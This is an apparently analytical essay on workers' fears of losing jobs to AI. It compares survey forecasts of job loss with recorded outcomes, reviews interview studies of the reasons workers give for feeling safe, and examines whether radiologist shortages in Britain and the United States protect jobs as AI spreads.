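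Even the corrected 4.5 percent is far below what workers expect. It is about 1.3 percent a year over about three and a half years, while the average forecast of 20 percent over two years is about 11 percent a year. For that forecast to be right, people would have to lose jobs to AI about eight times as fast as workers say they have so far.

### How well did workers predict job loss before AI?

German and Australian employees overestimated their risk of job loss by a factor of about two, and older Americans overestimated it by more. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used a survey that asked workers over 50 for the percent chance that they would lose their job in the next 12 months and later asked what had happened. The average answer was 15.7 percent, but only 3.1 percent lost their job involuntarily.

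Their answers were still informative. For each additional point in a person's answer, the actual risk rose by about 0.08 points, even after Hendren accounted for occupation, industry, pay and years in the job. About 2 percent of people who answered zero lost their jobs, so about 6 percent of otherwise similar people who answered 50 would have. The relationship was nearly as strong when he compared the same person's answers in different years. Workers therefore seem to notice changes in their own situation, such as a lost client or a new manager who avoids them.

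Part of the overestimate may be error. Someone whose true risk is 3 percent can't give an answer much below it but can give one far above it, so careless answers push the average up. If fear of AI predicted job loss with the same small slope as these answers, the five extra points of fear in exposed occupations would correspond to about 0.4 points of extra risk, far too little for the household survey to detect. The true figure could be larger, because individual errors partly cancel out in the average of a large group.

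Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, also found that workers' expectations predicted later job losses better than age, education and similar facts did alone. Many losses still come as a surprise. In a 2019 post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph followed household heads for a year after they had estimated their risk of losing their jobs. Of those who became unemployed, 10 percent had put the risk above 80 percent, compared with 2 percent of those who kept their jobs. But 38 percent of those who became unemployed had put it below 10 percent.

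Whether workers are too pessimistic depends partly on what counts as losing a job. *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances* (Pettinicchi and Vellekoop, 2019) linked almost 20,000 Dutch survey answers to official records of employment contracts, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

| Dutch workers, over 12 months | Share |
|---|---|
| Average expected chance of losing the job | 17.7% |
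| Contract ended for any reason | 21.9% |
| Contract ended and the worker left the firm | 18.1% |
| Contract ended and the worker received unemployment benefits | 3.8% |

Dutch workers were almost exactly right by the measure in the table's third row, but they overestimated their risk more than fourfold by the measure in the last row. Around a quarter of Dutch employees had temporary or flexible contracts at the time, and many probably thought of an expiring contract as a possible job loss, even if they expected to find another job quickly. Survey questions about AI can be ambiguous in the same way. A copywriter may count a move to another team as losing her job to AI, while an economist looking at unemployment figures would not count it as a job loss.

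*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a paper from Australia's central bank, found that workers overestimate their chance of losing their job most in downturns. Unemployed people typically underestimate how long they will be out of work. Workers who still have jobs may therefore also worry too little about how long it would take to find another.

This record covers job loss from any cause, and workers know a good deal about their own employer. A clerk may have heard that her firm is losing money, but she has no inside knowledge of what AI will be able to do in two years, or of how many more orders her firm will get if its prices fall. Her forecast of losing her job to AI could easily be less accurate than her forecast of losing it for any reason.

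### Has the general fear of job loss risen?

If workers really expected AI to eliminate so many jobs, their fear of losing a job for any reason should have risen too. Hartley and colleagues put this general fear at 16 to 18 percent a year when they compare it with fear of AI, and later cite 13 percent for 2024, from the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations.

The original data support the lower figure. The average was 13.8 percent in August 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026), and 13.9 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Inflation Expectations Hold at 3.9% as Job Concerns Grow* (2026). Both are close to the average of 13.4 percent for June 2013 to December 2025 in CEIC's *United States Survey of Consumer Expectations*, a commercial copy of the series. The record high was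 20.9 percent, in April 2020.

Americans were about as afraid of losing their jobs in October 2026 as in an average month since 2013. If they had added an 11 percent yearly risk from AI to the usual 13 percent, the figure would be around 23 percent, higher than at the start of the pandemic. AI may have replaced other worries, such as a takeover or a recession. The samples also differ, because the New York Fed asks only household heads. The most likely explanation is that people give a higher number when a question names a threat, because the threat is then easier to imagine. If so, the 20 percent overstates how much AI has changed workers' view of their own prospects, and the wording of the question explains part of the gap between workers' fears and what happened.

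As in other polls, people were more pessimistic about the country than about their own prospects. In the same October survey, they put the chance that national unemployment would be higher in a year at 45.3 percent, the highest since April 2020.

### Foresight or misreading

Hartley and colleagues leave open whether workers foresee losses still to come or misread their own experience with AI. In support of foresight, an extra ten hours a week of AI use was associated with 3.2 points more expected risk among AI users with similar demographics in the same broad occupation. Someone who uses AI for much of the day may know more about what it can do in her job than an economist working from a list of tasks. The fall in early-career hiring also suggests that employers have begun to adjust, and experienced workers could be noticing that before it affects them.

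But using AI could mislead a worker about her job security, because seeing it do one of her tasks doesn't show her how demand for her work will change or what her employer will do with the time she saves. Some people could also be using AI more because they already think their jobs are at risk and want to keep up.

Workers may also be right about their occupation and wrong about themselves, if employers go on cutting hiring instead of dismissing staff.

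Researchers would have to follow individual workers to learn whether their expectations reflect foresight or a misreading of their risk. If they reflect foresight, workers who gave high estimates in 2025 should lose their jobs more often by 2027 than workers in the same occupation who gave low ones, whereas if they reflect misreading, the two groups should lose jobs at about the same rate. Hartley and colleagues probably have enough respondents to test this. If about 6,000 AI users answered the question, about 600 put their risk above 50 percent and 2,400 put it below 5 percent. In Hendren's data, people whose answers differed that much also differed by at least four percentage points in their rate of actual job loss over a year, and groups of this size are large enough to detect such a difference.

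To check workers' expectations, researchers have to find the same people again, and those who have lost their jobs may be the hardest to reach. Linking survey answers to official records solves this, as the Dutch study shows, but respondents have to agree to the link. The New York Fed could also ask its panel about AI, because it keeps each household head for up to a year.

Any test of workers' expectations has to allow for people who act on their fear. A translator who sees her work declining and retrains before her agency cuts her will be recorded as having left voluntarily. Hendren's measure leaves out people who quit or retired, so it would omit her correct forecast. Counting changes of occupation as well as dismissals would catch some of these cases.

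### What the expectation itself changes

People act on the fear of losing a job whether or not they lose it. Hendren found that spouses of workers who put their risk of job loss above 50 percent were about two percentage points more likely to start working than spouses of workers who put it at zero. This is a large effect, since only 3.9 percent of spouses started work in an average two-year period. It was just as strong among couples in which the worker kept the job.

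Hendren also used a second survey to show that households cut food spending by 2.7 percent one to two years before the main earner became unemployed, while that person still had a job and the same income. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop found that Dutch workers who feared job loss bought cheaper cars and saved more.

Fear of AI doesn't seem to have the same effect on saving. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026) found that workers worried about losing their job to AI were more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their income over the next year. Among all workers, the share expecting to save less rose from 11 percent at the end of 2024 to 21 percent at the end of 2025. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* suggests that worried workers may already have been short of money, or expected to be. That is plausible, since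 people who can barely pay the rent can't save more, even if they fear losing their jobs. Part of the difference could also be that the Dutch researchers measured savings in official records, while the Boston survey asked about intentions.

The evidence is mixed on whether households that expect a job loss cut their spending less when it happens. Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph found that American households cut spending by 3.5 percent on average when the head of the household became unemployed, and by about 5 percent when the loss was a surprise. Stephens found little sign that people who expected the loss cut back less. In Australia, households cut spending by around 9 percent whether or not they had expected the loss.

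Workers who fear displacement can't easily buy private insurance against it, because workers know something about their own risk. Those who know their jobs are at risk are the most eager to buy, so an insurer has to charge everyone a high price, which drives away customers with safer jobs. Hendren estimated that insurers would need customers to pay at least 70 percent more than the expected cost of their claims, and probably over 300 percent more. By his highest estimates, workers would be willing to pay about 60 percent more. An American company began selling such policies in 2008 and stopped the next year.

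If customers' fear of AI were unrelated to their actual risk, this problem would disappear, because frightened customers would be no more likely than calm ones to file a claim. An insurer might still refuse to sell coverage, since AI could displace many policyholders in the same year.

Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025) found in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk* that unemployed people in Austria preferred firms that had laid off fewer workers in the past, but were often wrong about which firms those were. Judging which employers will replace staff with AI is probably even harder, because there is little history to go on.

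The evidence on careers is the weakest. EMARKETER's *Workers are prepping for AI-led shifts before seeing real-time role changes* describes a survey by Workera, a company that sells AI skills assessments, in which 76 percent of American workers planned to learn new AI skills in 2026. Only 10 percent expected AI to cost them their job, so most were preparing for something milder than displacement, if they followed through. The Chinese students whom Zhang, Long and Chen surveyed also reported only their intentions. Enrolment records would be more useful, because a degree is slow and expensive to change. A student who gives up accounting because she expects AI to replace accountants has to live with that choice even if she is wrong.

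## What do workers say protects them?

Polls can measure how many workers expect AI to take their jobs, but they seldom cover why the others feel safe. Researchers have mostly studied those reasons through long interviews with small groups. For *AI in the Workplace* (2026), Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian interviewed 24 people for an hour each between January and April 2024. Eight worked in IT, eight were waiters and other restaurant and bar staff, and eight were doctors. They were asked about hours, pay, colleagues and job security, first in their current jobs and then in a future where they worked with AI.

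### Programmers, waiters and doctors

Twenty of the 24 workers felt secure in their jobs at the time, including all eight doctors. The doctors pointed to the shortage of doctors and specialists, favourable employment laws and support from their organisations. Six IT workers felt secure because their roles were vital, the law protected them, their employer supported them or they were meeting expectations. The other two worried about the economic crisis. Six of the restaurant staff felt secure because they were good at the work, competent people were hard to find or their employer supported them. One who had just started felt insecure.

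The answers changed when people imagined working with AI. Five IT workers thought they would have to keep learning to stay employed. Four did not fear layoffs, either because they expected to remain "the brain" of the partnership or were adamant that AI was not there to take their jobs. Three thought their jobs would become less secure as AI became more competent.

Four of the restaurant staff expected their jobs to be safe. They thought that their roles were pivotal, that restaurants would still need people, that their employer would support them, or that AI would not advance far enough in their lifetime. Two expected AI to replace them because the work was manual and not mentally demanding. The new recruit expected to be the first to lose their job.

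Four of the eight doctors still felt secure because they expected doctors to do the thinking and remain responsible for patients. A fifth relied on a government contract for security but expected other doctors to lose their jobs. The remaining three expected their security to decline. One thought general practice was vulnerable, and another expected less demand for doctors. The third expected a surplus of doctors in city hospitals that could afford AI, and was considering a private practice in a village.

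Doctors were the most secure group in 2024, but three out of eight people in every group expected AI to make them less secure. The shortage was prominent in the doctors' reasons for feeling safe at the time, while those who expected to be safe later talked about judgement and responsibility. Some also expected to keep their jobs on worse terms, and three doctors thought hospitals would recover the cost of AI by cutting their salaries.

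Ghosh and colleagues concluded that people in all three groups largely expected their job security to stay the same, but the majority was narrow. Their rule was to record a decline when a group was split between "no change" and "decline", and the restaurant staff came close to a split, with four expecting no change and three expecting a decline. They later write that participants did not see AI as a threat to their job security, which is too strong because nine of the 24 did.

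Eight people per group is too few to rank the groups. If three quarters of all doctors felt secure, eight doctors picked at random would all say so about one time in ten. The researchers also recruited through social media and word of mouth, not at random. Six of the eight doctors were in Asia and seven of the eight restaurant staff were in Europe, so differences in national labour laws and shortages may explain some of the gap between the two groups. No participant was older than 46, which leaves out the people with the most seniority to rely on.

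Participants also imagined different kinds of AI. Some waiters pictured a robot serving food, and others pictured software tracking stock. Five doctors imagined a system that would fetch a patient's history, while two imagined one that would diagnose and plan treatment. One doctor said there would be no place for him if AI made the diagnosis and prescribed the medicine. Whether doctors expected to be safe may therefore have depended as much on the AI they imagined as on anything about medicine.

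The interviews also date from early 2024, when the IT workers were using ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Only two of the restaurant staff had tried ChatGPT, and no doctor reported using AI to treat patients. AI has become far more capable since then, so workers who were calm about Copilot may now be worried.

### Six reasons and what each would predict

The study is much more useful for the reasons workers give than for its percentages. The four reasons that matter most for the argument about AI are shortage, legal protection, mental demand and learning. Workers also mentioned length of service and their employer's support. Each reason implies something researchers could look for in employment data.

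| Reason for feeling safe | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Few people have the skill | AI fills vacancies before it displaces anyone, so occupations with many vacancies shrink later than others |
| The law protects the job | Dismissals stay rare where they are difficult, and occupations that require a human hold up better than equally exposed ones that don't |
| The work takes thought | Manual jobs go before mentally demanding ones |
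| The worker keeps learning | Within one occupation, people who learn lose their jobs less often than people who don't |
| Long service | The newest staff go first, and employers hire fewer beginners |
| Employer support | The same job is safer at some firms than at others that use AI just as much |

Two of these come mainly from people who thought they lacked the protection. The waiters who expected to be replaced implied that a job requiring thinking would have protected them, and the new recruit implied that a few years' service would have. They had never had to test either protection, which makes it easy to believe that it keeps other people's jobs safer.

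### Shortage and responsibility

The protection from a shortage should run out at some point. Suppose a hospital has work for 100 doctors and employs 80. If AI saves a fifth of the work, 80 doctors are exactly enough and nobody has to leave. If it saves 30 percent, there is work for only 70. The doctors could be right to feel secure for years and then find that ten of them are surplus. New graduates would notice earlier, because the vacancies disappear before the jobs do. (If patients come more often once care is cheaper, the protection lasts longer.)

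In one of 20 interviews with professionals for Röder's (2025) master's thesis, *The impact of (generative) AI in white-collar professions*, an office worker said their industry was so short of staff that employers had little to gain from layoffs, at least for now.

The employment laws that Ghosh's participants mentioned protect people who already have a job. These laws might save a programmer's job in one country while a programmer elsewhere is dismissed, but they give employers no reason to hire anyone. The doctor with the government contract seems to have understood this, and expected to keep the post while others lost theirs.

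The doctors who said they would still be responsible for patients meant that a human has to answer for the result. Some of the 19 translators interviewed in January and February 2026 for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) made the same argument. A legal translator said that whoever uses an AI draft remains responsible for it and has to keep watching it. Another translator said that nobody can hold the software accountable for its mistakes.

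But a rule that someone must be accountable doesn't determine how many people an employer needs. One radiologist in *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026) expected AI to make each colleague faster, so that departments might need fewer of them. A doctor would still be responsible for every scan. In that case, responsibility would keep the occupation from disappearing but do much less to protect someone whose colleagues could cover her work.

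Chupetlovska and colleagues interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI, and only four brought up job loss. The interviews were about trust in AI, so some of the other 14 may have worried without saying so. Most doubted that AI could ever fully replace them, partly because each tool does one narrow task. Software that looks for prostate cancer may miss a rectal cancer on the same scan. Radiologists also discuss findings with other doctors and with patients, and someone has to check the software's output.

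A shortage or a law can protect a doctor however good the software is. The limits of narrow AI tools protect radiologists only as long as the tools stay narrow. In *Physicians’ attitudes and acceptance towards artificial intelligence in medical care*, a German interview study, some doctors feared that AI would take over their tasks and make their expertise less valuable.

### Is it the thinking or the manual work that protects?

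Workers disagree about which kind of work is safe. Two restaurant workers in Ghosh's study thought they were replaceable because their work was manual, while several office workers in Röder's study thought the manual part of their jobs would be the hardest for AI to take over. The two groups were probably picturing different machines, such as a robot that carries plates and a chatbot that does paperwork.

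*Working with service robots in the dining room* (Mejia, Crandell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 42 American restaurant and food-service workers whose employers had introduced such robots. The robots carried heavy trays, and most workers agreed that this spared them strain. One said it made little difference because staff still had to walk to the table and unload the robot. The researchers reached the restaurants through a robot manufacturer and suspected that some workers felt obliged to praise the robots, so the interviews probably understate how much staff disliked them.

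Scientists describe manual skills that are also mentally demanding. Anthropic (2025) used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals, and the 125 scientists among them generally did not fear displacement. One microbiologist had to judge from the colour of bacterial cells when to begin the next step, which people learn by seeing it done and rarely write down. This fits the suggestion by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that AI replaces textbook knowledge more readily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, mental difficulty may not be what protects people, since learning from a textbook can be mentally demanding too.

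### Learning as protection and as pressure

Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. They sold design, programming, marketing and writing services, and most were still students. Such freelancers have no employer to support them and no protection from dismissal, and they compete in a market with far more workers than jobs. Learning is one of the few protections left to them. Ten of the 30 said AI had forced them to change or update their skills.

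Some freelancers described how little using AI could do to protect them as a group. One said freelancers he knew used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now do it for one, two or three. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template websites. Another said clients offered her less because they could do the work with AI themselves. Hasan calls this the adoption bind, in which each freelancer takes up AI to stay ahead while competitors and clients using the same tools push down prices. No freelancer said their own use of AI had lowered their prices, so the bind is a hypothesis, as Hasan says.

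Learning to use AI could protect individual workers without protecting their occupation. If ten designers compete for six jobs and four of them learn to use AI, those four may be safe. If all ten learn, there are still six jobs, or fewer if each designer now works faster. Comparing people who learn with people who don't would show a benefit in the first case, but not whether the total number of jobs had changed.

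In Anthropic's larger interview study, among Claude users whose work had not slowed down, those who reported the largest gains in speed felt the most threatened. The IT workers Ghosh and colleagues met in 2024 saw learning mostly as a way to stay employed. Software professionals in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) described continuous learning as a source of pressure, and one wasn't sure which skills to develop. Although a study of stress will naturally bring out complaints, this uncertainty matters because learning can protect workers only if they can tell what to learn.

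### Length of service and the employer

Seniority within a firm is different from experience in a trade. The new waiter in Ghosh's study worried about seniority, because a restaurant that needs fewer staff may dismiss its newest employee first. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi, 2026) covers people with plenty of experience but hardly any seniority. Its 21 participants in India, aged 57 on average, had taken or were about to take new work after their main career. Several thought their judgement gave them an advantage over younger colleagues. An illustrator who had moved into AI-assisted film-making said that someone who can draw gets to a usable scene faster than someone who can only type requests.

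Customers did not always want to pay for experience. A writer in the study had earned about four or five cents a word, but younger freelancers were now offering to work for one cent. One of his clients, who had never cared much about quality, told him that AI did the work for free. A content strategist's monthly workload fell from 1,000 pieces to 650 after the employer brought in an AI tool.

Two long-established translators interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues, both over 65, could turn down work that didn't meet their standards. A younger translator employed by a company felt pressure from her managers to use AI and work faster. Reputation seems to have protected the older two better than an employer protected her, though they may also have needed the money less. Long experience didn't reassure everyone in the American restaurants, where a waiter with 25 years in the industry called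 the robot "the beginning of the end".

Employer support came up in all three of Ghosh's groups, but Röder's interviews suggest that it is sometimes just slow adoption of AI. Two people felt safe because their organisations had barely begun to use it. That is a reason to feel safe only until the employer adopts more AI, and the worker may be the last to hear that plans have changed. In a separate survey of 189 office workers, Röder found that people who felt supported by their organisation were more satisfied with their jobs. The strongest predictor of low perceived security was how replaceable people thought they were, but the two measure nearly the same thing.

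### Human contact

Röder's participants most often said that the need for human interaction protected their work, a reason given by 15 of the 20. A buyer said that trust would still matter in negotiations, and a sales agent at a luxury hotel described contact with guests as essential to the service. Ghosh's participants didn't mention human interaction when they talked about job security, though the waiters among them valued talking to customers because it made the work meaningful. Perhaps a luxury hotel can charge for personal attention in a way that an ordinary restaurant can't.

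Customer service representatives deal with people all day, yet their numbers are falling, so personal contact probably protects jobs only where customers care who they are dealing with. A lorry dispatcher interviewed for Anthropic's 2025 study was trying to specialise in personal contact but did not expect even that to be necessary in the long run. Of the 1,000 people in the study's general sample, 41 percent felt secure and thought human skills were irreplaceable, while 55 percent were anxious about AI's effect on their future.

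### Drawing the line below oneself

Sixteen of Hasan's 30 freelancers said that AI was replacing freelance work, and 11 of the 16 thought it was happening to someone else. Of those 11, five said it was happening to beginners or people who didn't update their skills, three said it was happening to basic tasks such as banners and simple logos, and three said it was happening in other fields. A web developer, for example, thought AI had been very bad for graphic designers and writers, while web work was still in high demand.

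Röder found a similar pattern among office workers. Ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their field, and 12 saw little threat to their own employability. At least five must have held both views.

These people may be right about themselves, but the studies mostly interviewed workers who still had work. Hasan included only freelancers who had completed at least three paid projects, earned more than 300 dollars and still had an active profile, which excluded beginners who never found a client. An illustrator who still gets commissions can explain why her experience protects her, but an equally experienced one who has given up might have said the same thing two years earlier.

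## Does a shortage of workers protect those who have the skill?

Several of the doctors Ghosh and colleagues interviewed felt secure because hospitals could not find enough doctors. That protection lasts only until AI makes up for the shortage. If a service needs 100 specialists and has 85, it still needs all 85 when AI saves 15 percent of the work, but if AI saves 25 percent, it has ten too many unless demand grows.

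Demand would have to grow by about 13 percent to keep all 85 workers busy. It could grow because the service becomes cheaper, as in the demand-response formula, or for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population.

Even without growth, the service may not have to dismiss anyone. About 3 percent of specialist radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, leave Britain's National Health Service (NHS) each year, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. At that rate, a service that stopped hiring would shrink from 85 specialists to 75 in four years, but it would have no jobs for new graduates. Training a radiologist in Britain takes almost six years on average, so a doctor who starts training during a shortage can qualify during a surplus.

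### Ten years after Hinton's advice

Radiologists are the usual example in arguments about whether a shortage protects people from AI. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*

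Hinton was closer to right about the software than about radiologists' jobs. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and help draft reports. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Hinton said in 2025 he had meant only image analysis.

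The number of active radiologists in the United States has meanwhile grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. In May 2026 a recruitment site for radiologists carried 7,469 job advertisements, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The site may count some jobs more than once, but rising pay also points to a real shortage. Radiologists reported average pay of $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent in a year.

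Young American doctors did not take Hinton's advice either. Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026) reported that training programmes offered a record 1,478 places this year, 5 percent more than last year. AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site, reported that diagnostic radiology programmes filled 1,066 of the 1,083 places on the most common route. In 2022 they filled 996 of 997.

The APDR, which represents the directors of American radiology programmes, found 15.5 percent fewer radiology applicants than in 2023. The timing would fit a fear of generative AI, but the count doesn't show why people chose other specialties. In Britain, by contrast, the number of applicants for each radiology training post rose from four in 2013 to about 11 in 2025, though some of that increase may come from doctors applying to more specialties at once.

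Predictions of displacement can also prolong a shortage. If Hinton had persuaded one in ten American radiology trainees to choose another specialty, about 100 fewer radiologists would have qualified each year. Students who avoid an occupation because they fear AI may therefore make its existing workers scarcer, and their jobs safer, for a while.

Radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, are also scarce in some places. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, put their number in the San Francisco Bay Area at 2,920, about 600 fewer than expected for a labour market of that size. Employers there made roughly one hire for every four advertisements over the past year. Jones and his co-author run training programmes for such jobs, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage. They also warn that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners used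 to learn on, but they give no figures.

### Unmet need and actual vacancies

The invented service needs 100 specialists, but it may not be willing to pay for them. The Royal College estimates in its British census that the NHS is 2,313 full-time specialist radiologists short, or 32 percent of the number it needs. In 2025, 22 percent of patients waited more than six weeks for a scan, against a target of 1 percent. Yet 38 percent of radiology departments had a hiring freeze at some point that year, twice as many as in 2024.

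One radiologist who passed the final examinations in March 2025 did not get a job until December, because hospitals cancelled several posts for lack of money. Such delays may still be unusual. About 70 percent of radiologists who finished training in 2024 had a permanent senior post within a year, almost the same share as for those who finished in 2022.

An employer that is short of money can use the time AI saves to cut staff instead of meeting unmet need. If AI reduces the work by 10 percent, a service with 85 specialists can shorten its waiting list, or it can leave the list as it is and do the same work with 77. The shortage protects all 85 jobs only if the employer chooses to shorten the list.

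In 2025, British hospitals spent £362 million on having outside companies read scans, on overtime and on temporary doctors. The Royal College calculates that this would pay the salaries of 3,033 full-time specialists, more than the whole shortfall. If AI saved a lot of time, hospitals would probably cut this spending before they cut permanent staff, who therefore have some extra protection. Doctors who work mainly for the outside companies have less protection. Britain has about 650 of them, and three quarters trained abroad. Around three in ten NHS radiologists also do some work for these companies, and they could lose part of their income without losing their jobs.

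The Royal College campaigns for more training posts, and its estimate of need depends heavily on how many scans doctors request. It also thinks many of those scans do not help patients. If hospitals stopped doing them, some of the shortage would disappear even without AI. In the United States, a report covered in Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) found that the shortage of radiologists was real but smaller and more local than people believed.

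### How much did the shortage have to do with it?

AI has saved British radiologists so little time that they have hardly needed the shortage of radiologists to protect their jobs. Three quarters of departments used AI in 2025, most often to mark features of interest on a scan. Of the department heads whose staff used it for that purpose, 13 percent said it had reduced the workload, 15 percent said it had increased it, and the rest saw no change. One radiologist found that software for stroke scans slowed the work down because it was often wrong and radiologists then had to explain why in their reports.

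These answers describe the year before the autumn of 2025, and AI has improved quickly since. Only 11 percent of departments were using it to draft reports. In those departments, 24 percent of heads said it had reduced the workload, the highest share for any use of AI.

AI has already saved more time in cancer treatment. British cancer centres use it to outline tumours and organs before radiotherapy, and an oncologist then checks the outlines. Of the centres that do this, 76 percent report less work, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. Radiologists may therefore be secure partly because of the kind of help AI has given them so far, and better software could change that.

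Demand has also grown quickly. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complex scans in Britain, such as CT and MRI, rose by 5.9 percent a year, or about a third in total, while the number of specialist radiologists rose by 3.9 percent a year. If the number of scans had stayed at its 2020 level and hospitals had hired just as many radiologists, today's shortfall would be about 9 percent instead of 32. Hospitals would probably have hired fewer in that case, so this overstates the effect of demand, but growing demand clearly explains much of the shortage.

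Little of this growth seems to be due to AI making scans cheaper. Britain's population is ageing, and clinical guidelines recommend more scans. Emergency departments also requested twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, although the number of visits per person hardly changed. AI may have added a little to the growth by speeding up the scanners, which leaves radiologists with more images to read.

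The third explanation is that radiologists do more than read scans. They spend about 48 percent of their time reading and reporting scans, sometimes while teaching. They spend another 16 percent in meetings where doctors from several specialties discuss patients, and 10 percent advising the doctors who request scans. Their time in these meetings has grown by 60 percent since 2015, to more than six hours a week.

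This limits how much scan-reading software can affect radiologists' jobs. To save 32 percent of a radiologist's time, the software would have to cut reporting time by two thirds. The table shows the same calculation for parts of Britain, assuming radiologists everywhere divide their time the same way.

| Area | Shortfall in 2025 | Cut in reporting time that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| South East Scotland | 16% | 33% |
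| London | 22% | 46% |
| UK average | 32% | 67% |
| North East England | 43% | 90% |
| North of Scotland | 50% | More than all of it |

A tool that halved reporting time would leave Edinburgh and London with more radiologists than they need while hospitals in the Highlands were still badly short of them. Most British radiologists who stay in the NHS take a job in the region where they trained, so a shortage elsewhere may not help them much. A specialist in brain scans also can't simply take over from a hospital's only specialist in bones and joints.

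A smaller time saving from AI would end the shortage of radiologists in the United States. Federal forecasters expect the country to have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs in 2038, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR). Unless that forecast already allows for AI, saving more than 10 percent of radiologists' time would end the shortage. Researchers at an ACR institute expect the workforce to grow by about 21 percent by 2055 and the number of scans to grow by between 17 and 25 percent, depending on the type. They conclude that the shortage will stay roughly the same if nothing else changes. But a 10 percent shortage, even one that lasts for decades, offers little protection if AI keeps improving.

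Fast-growing demand therefore seems more important than the shortage itself, which is largely a result of that demand. Radiologists' work besides reporting would matter more if AI became much better at reporting. Workers have neither protection if demand for their occupation is flat and the job is mostly one task. For example, if a town is short of proofreaders, AI can end the shortage in a few weeks.

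### Does scarcity attract automation?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Demographics and Automation* that a shortage of workers leads firms to automate. They studied industrial robots, which mostly do work that middle-aged production workers used to do. When a country's workforce ages, these workers become scarcer and more expensive, so firms have more reason to buy robots and engineers have more reason to develop them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries ageing faster adopted more robots, and ageing accounted for about a third of the differences in adoption between countries. The effect was stronger in industries that relied more on middle-aged workers and had more work that robots could do.

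The same incentive exists for AI. A tool that saves 10 percent of an American radiologist's time is worth about $57,000 a year to an employer who pays the average salary. For a Bay Area technologist on the local median of $142,000, the same saving is worth about $14,000. A software company that can build only one of the two tools will probably build the one for radiologists. Scarcity makes the difference larger, because it raises pay and leaves an employer who can't fill a vacancy with no cheaper option.

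The American College of Radiology's *When the Price of Labor and the Product Diverge* argues that radiology cannot meet demand only by training more people, and that AI is one of several ways to help with the shortage. It presents AI more as an aid to radiologists than as a substitute for them. But a hospital that buys AI because it can't hire enough radiologists will still have the tool when hiring becomes easier.

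The employers with the worst staff shortages may not be the first to adopt AI. Scotland and Northern Ireland both had a 28 percent shortfall of radiologists in 2025, but every hospital in Northern Ireland was using AI in radiology, compared with only 38 percent of Scottish health boards. Something other than the size of the shortage must explain the difference, perhaps money or national purchasing decisions. This is weak evidence because both places have few health authorities, but it suggests that a shortage gives employers a reason to adopt AI without ensuring that they can. In Northern Ireland, no department head thought AI had changed the workload.

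Employers can also respond to a shortage by outsourcing work or recruiting people trained abroad. British hospitals now send about 28 percent of CT scans to outside companies, and the share of specialist radiologists who trained abroad has risen from 29 to 38 percent since 2015. Both measures can weaken a worker's position long before AI does. Outsourcing may also make AI easier to introduce later, because a hospital that sends scans away as files and receives written reports has already separated reading scans from the rest of the radiologist's job.

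Remote work has spread in the United States too. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* found that almost half of the jobs at radiology groups owned by private equity firms were fully remote, compared with 13 percent at hospitals. A radiologist in a city with plenty of colleagues can now fill a rural vacancy without moving. This makes the shortage less local, which is good for patients and for radiologists who can't move, but it also means that rural radiologists compete with people all over the country.

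### When a tool lets other people do the work

AI could also end a shortage without saving experts any time, by letting people with less training do the experts' work. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson used four decades of American data on occupations and found that when automation removes a job's harder tasks, pay tends to fall and employment to rise. The reverse tends to happen when it removes the easier ones.

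Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks, such as adding up figures, and left them with problems that took more judgement. There are now fewer accounting clerks, and they earn more. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, keeping track of the stock, and their numbers have grown while their pay has fallen.

In the invented service, suppose that AI lets nurses safely do a quarter of the specialists' work. The specialists work no faster than before, but the service now needs only 75 of them, so ten are surplus again. Total employment may still have risen because the service has hired nurses. If so, a study of all healthcare jobs would find that AI had created work, but that would not reassure the ten surplus specialists.

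Hospitals already move some work from radiologists to other staff without using AI. In 2025, 79 percent of British radiology departments gave more work to staff with different training or hired more administrative support. Of those, 70 percent said this had made them more productive, while only 28 percent of the departments that had introduced AI said the same about AI. If the law allowed it, hospitals might extend the practice by having technologists handle simple scans with an AI system, since a technologist earns roughly a quarter of what a radiologist does. Technologists are also in short supply, which would slow this down.

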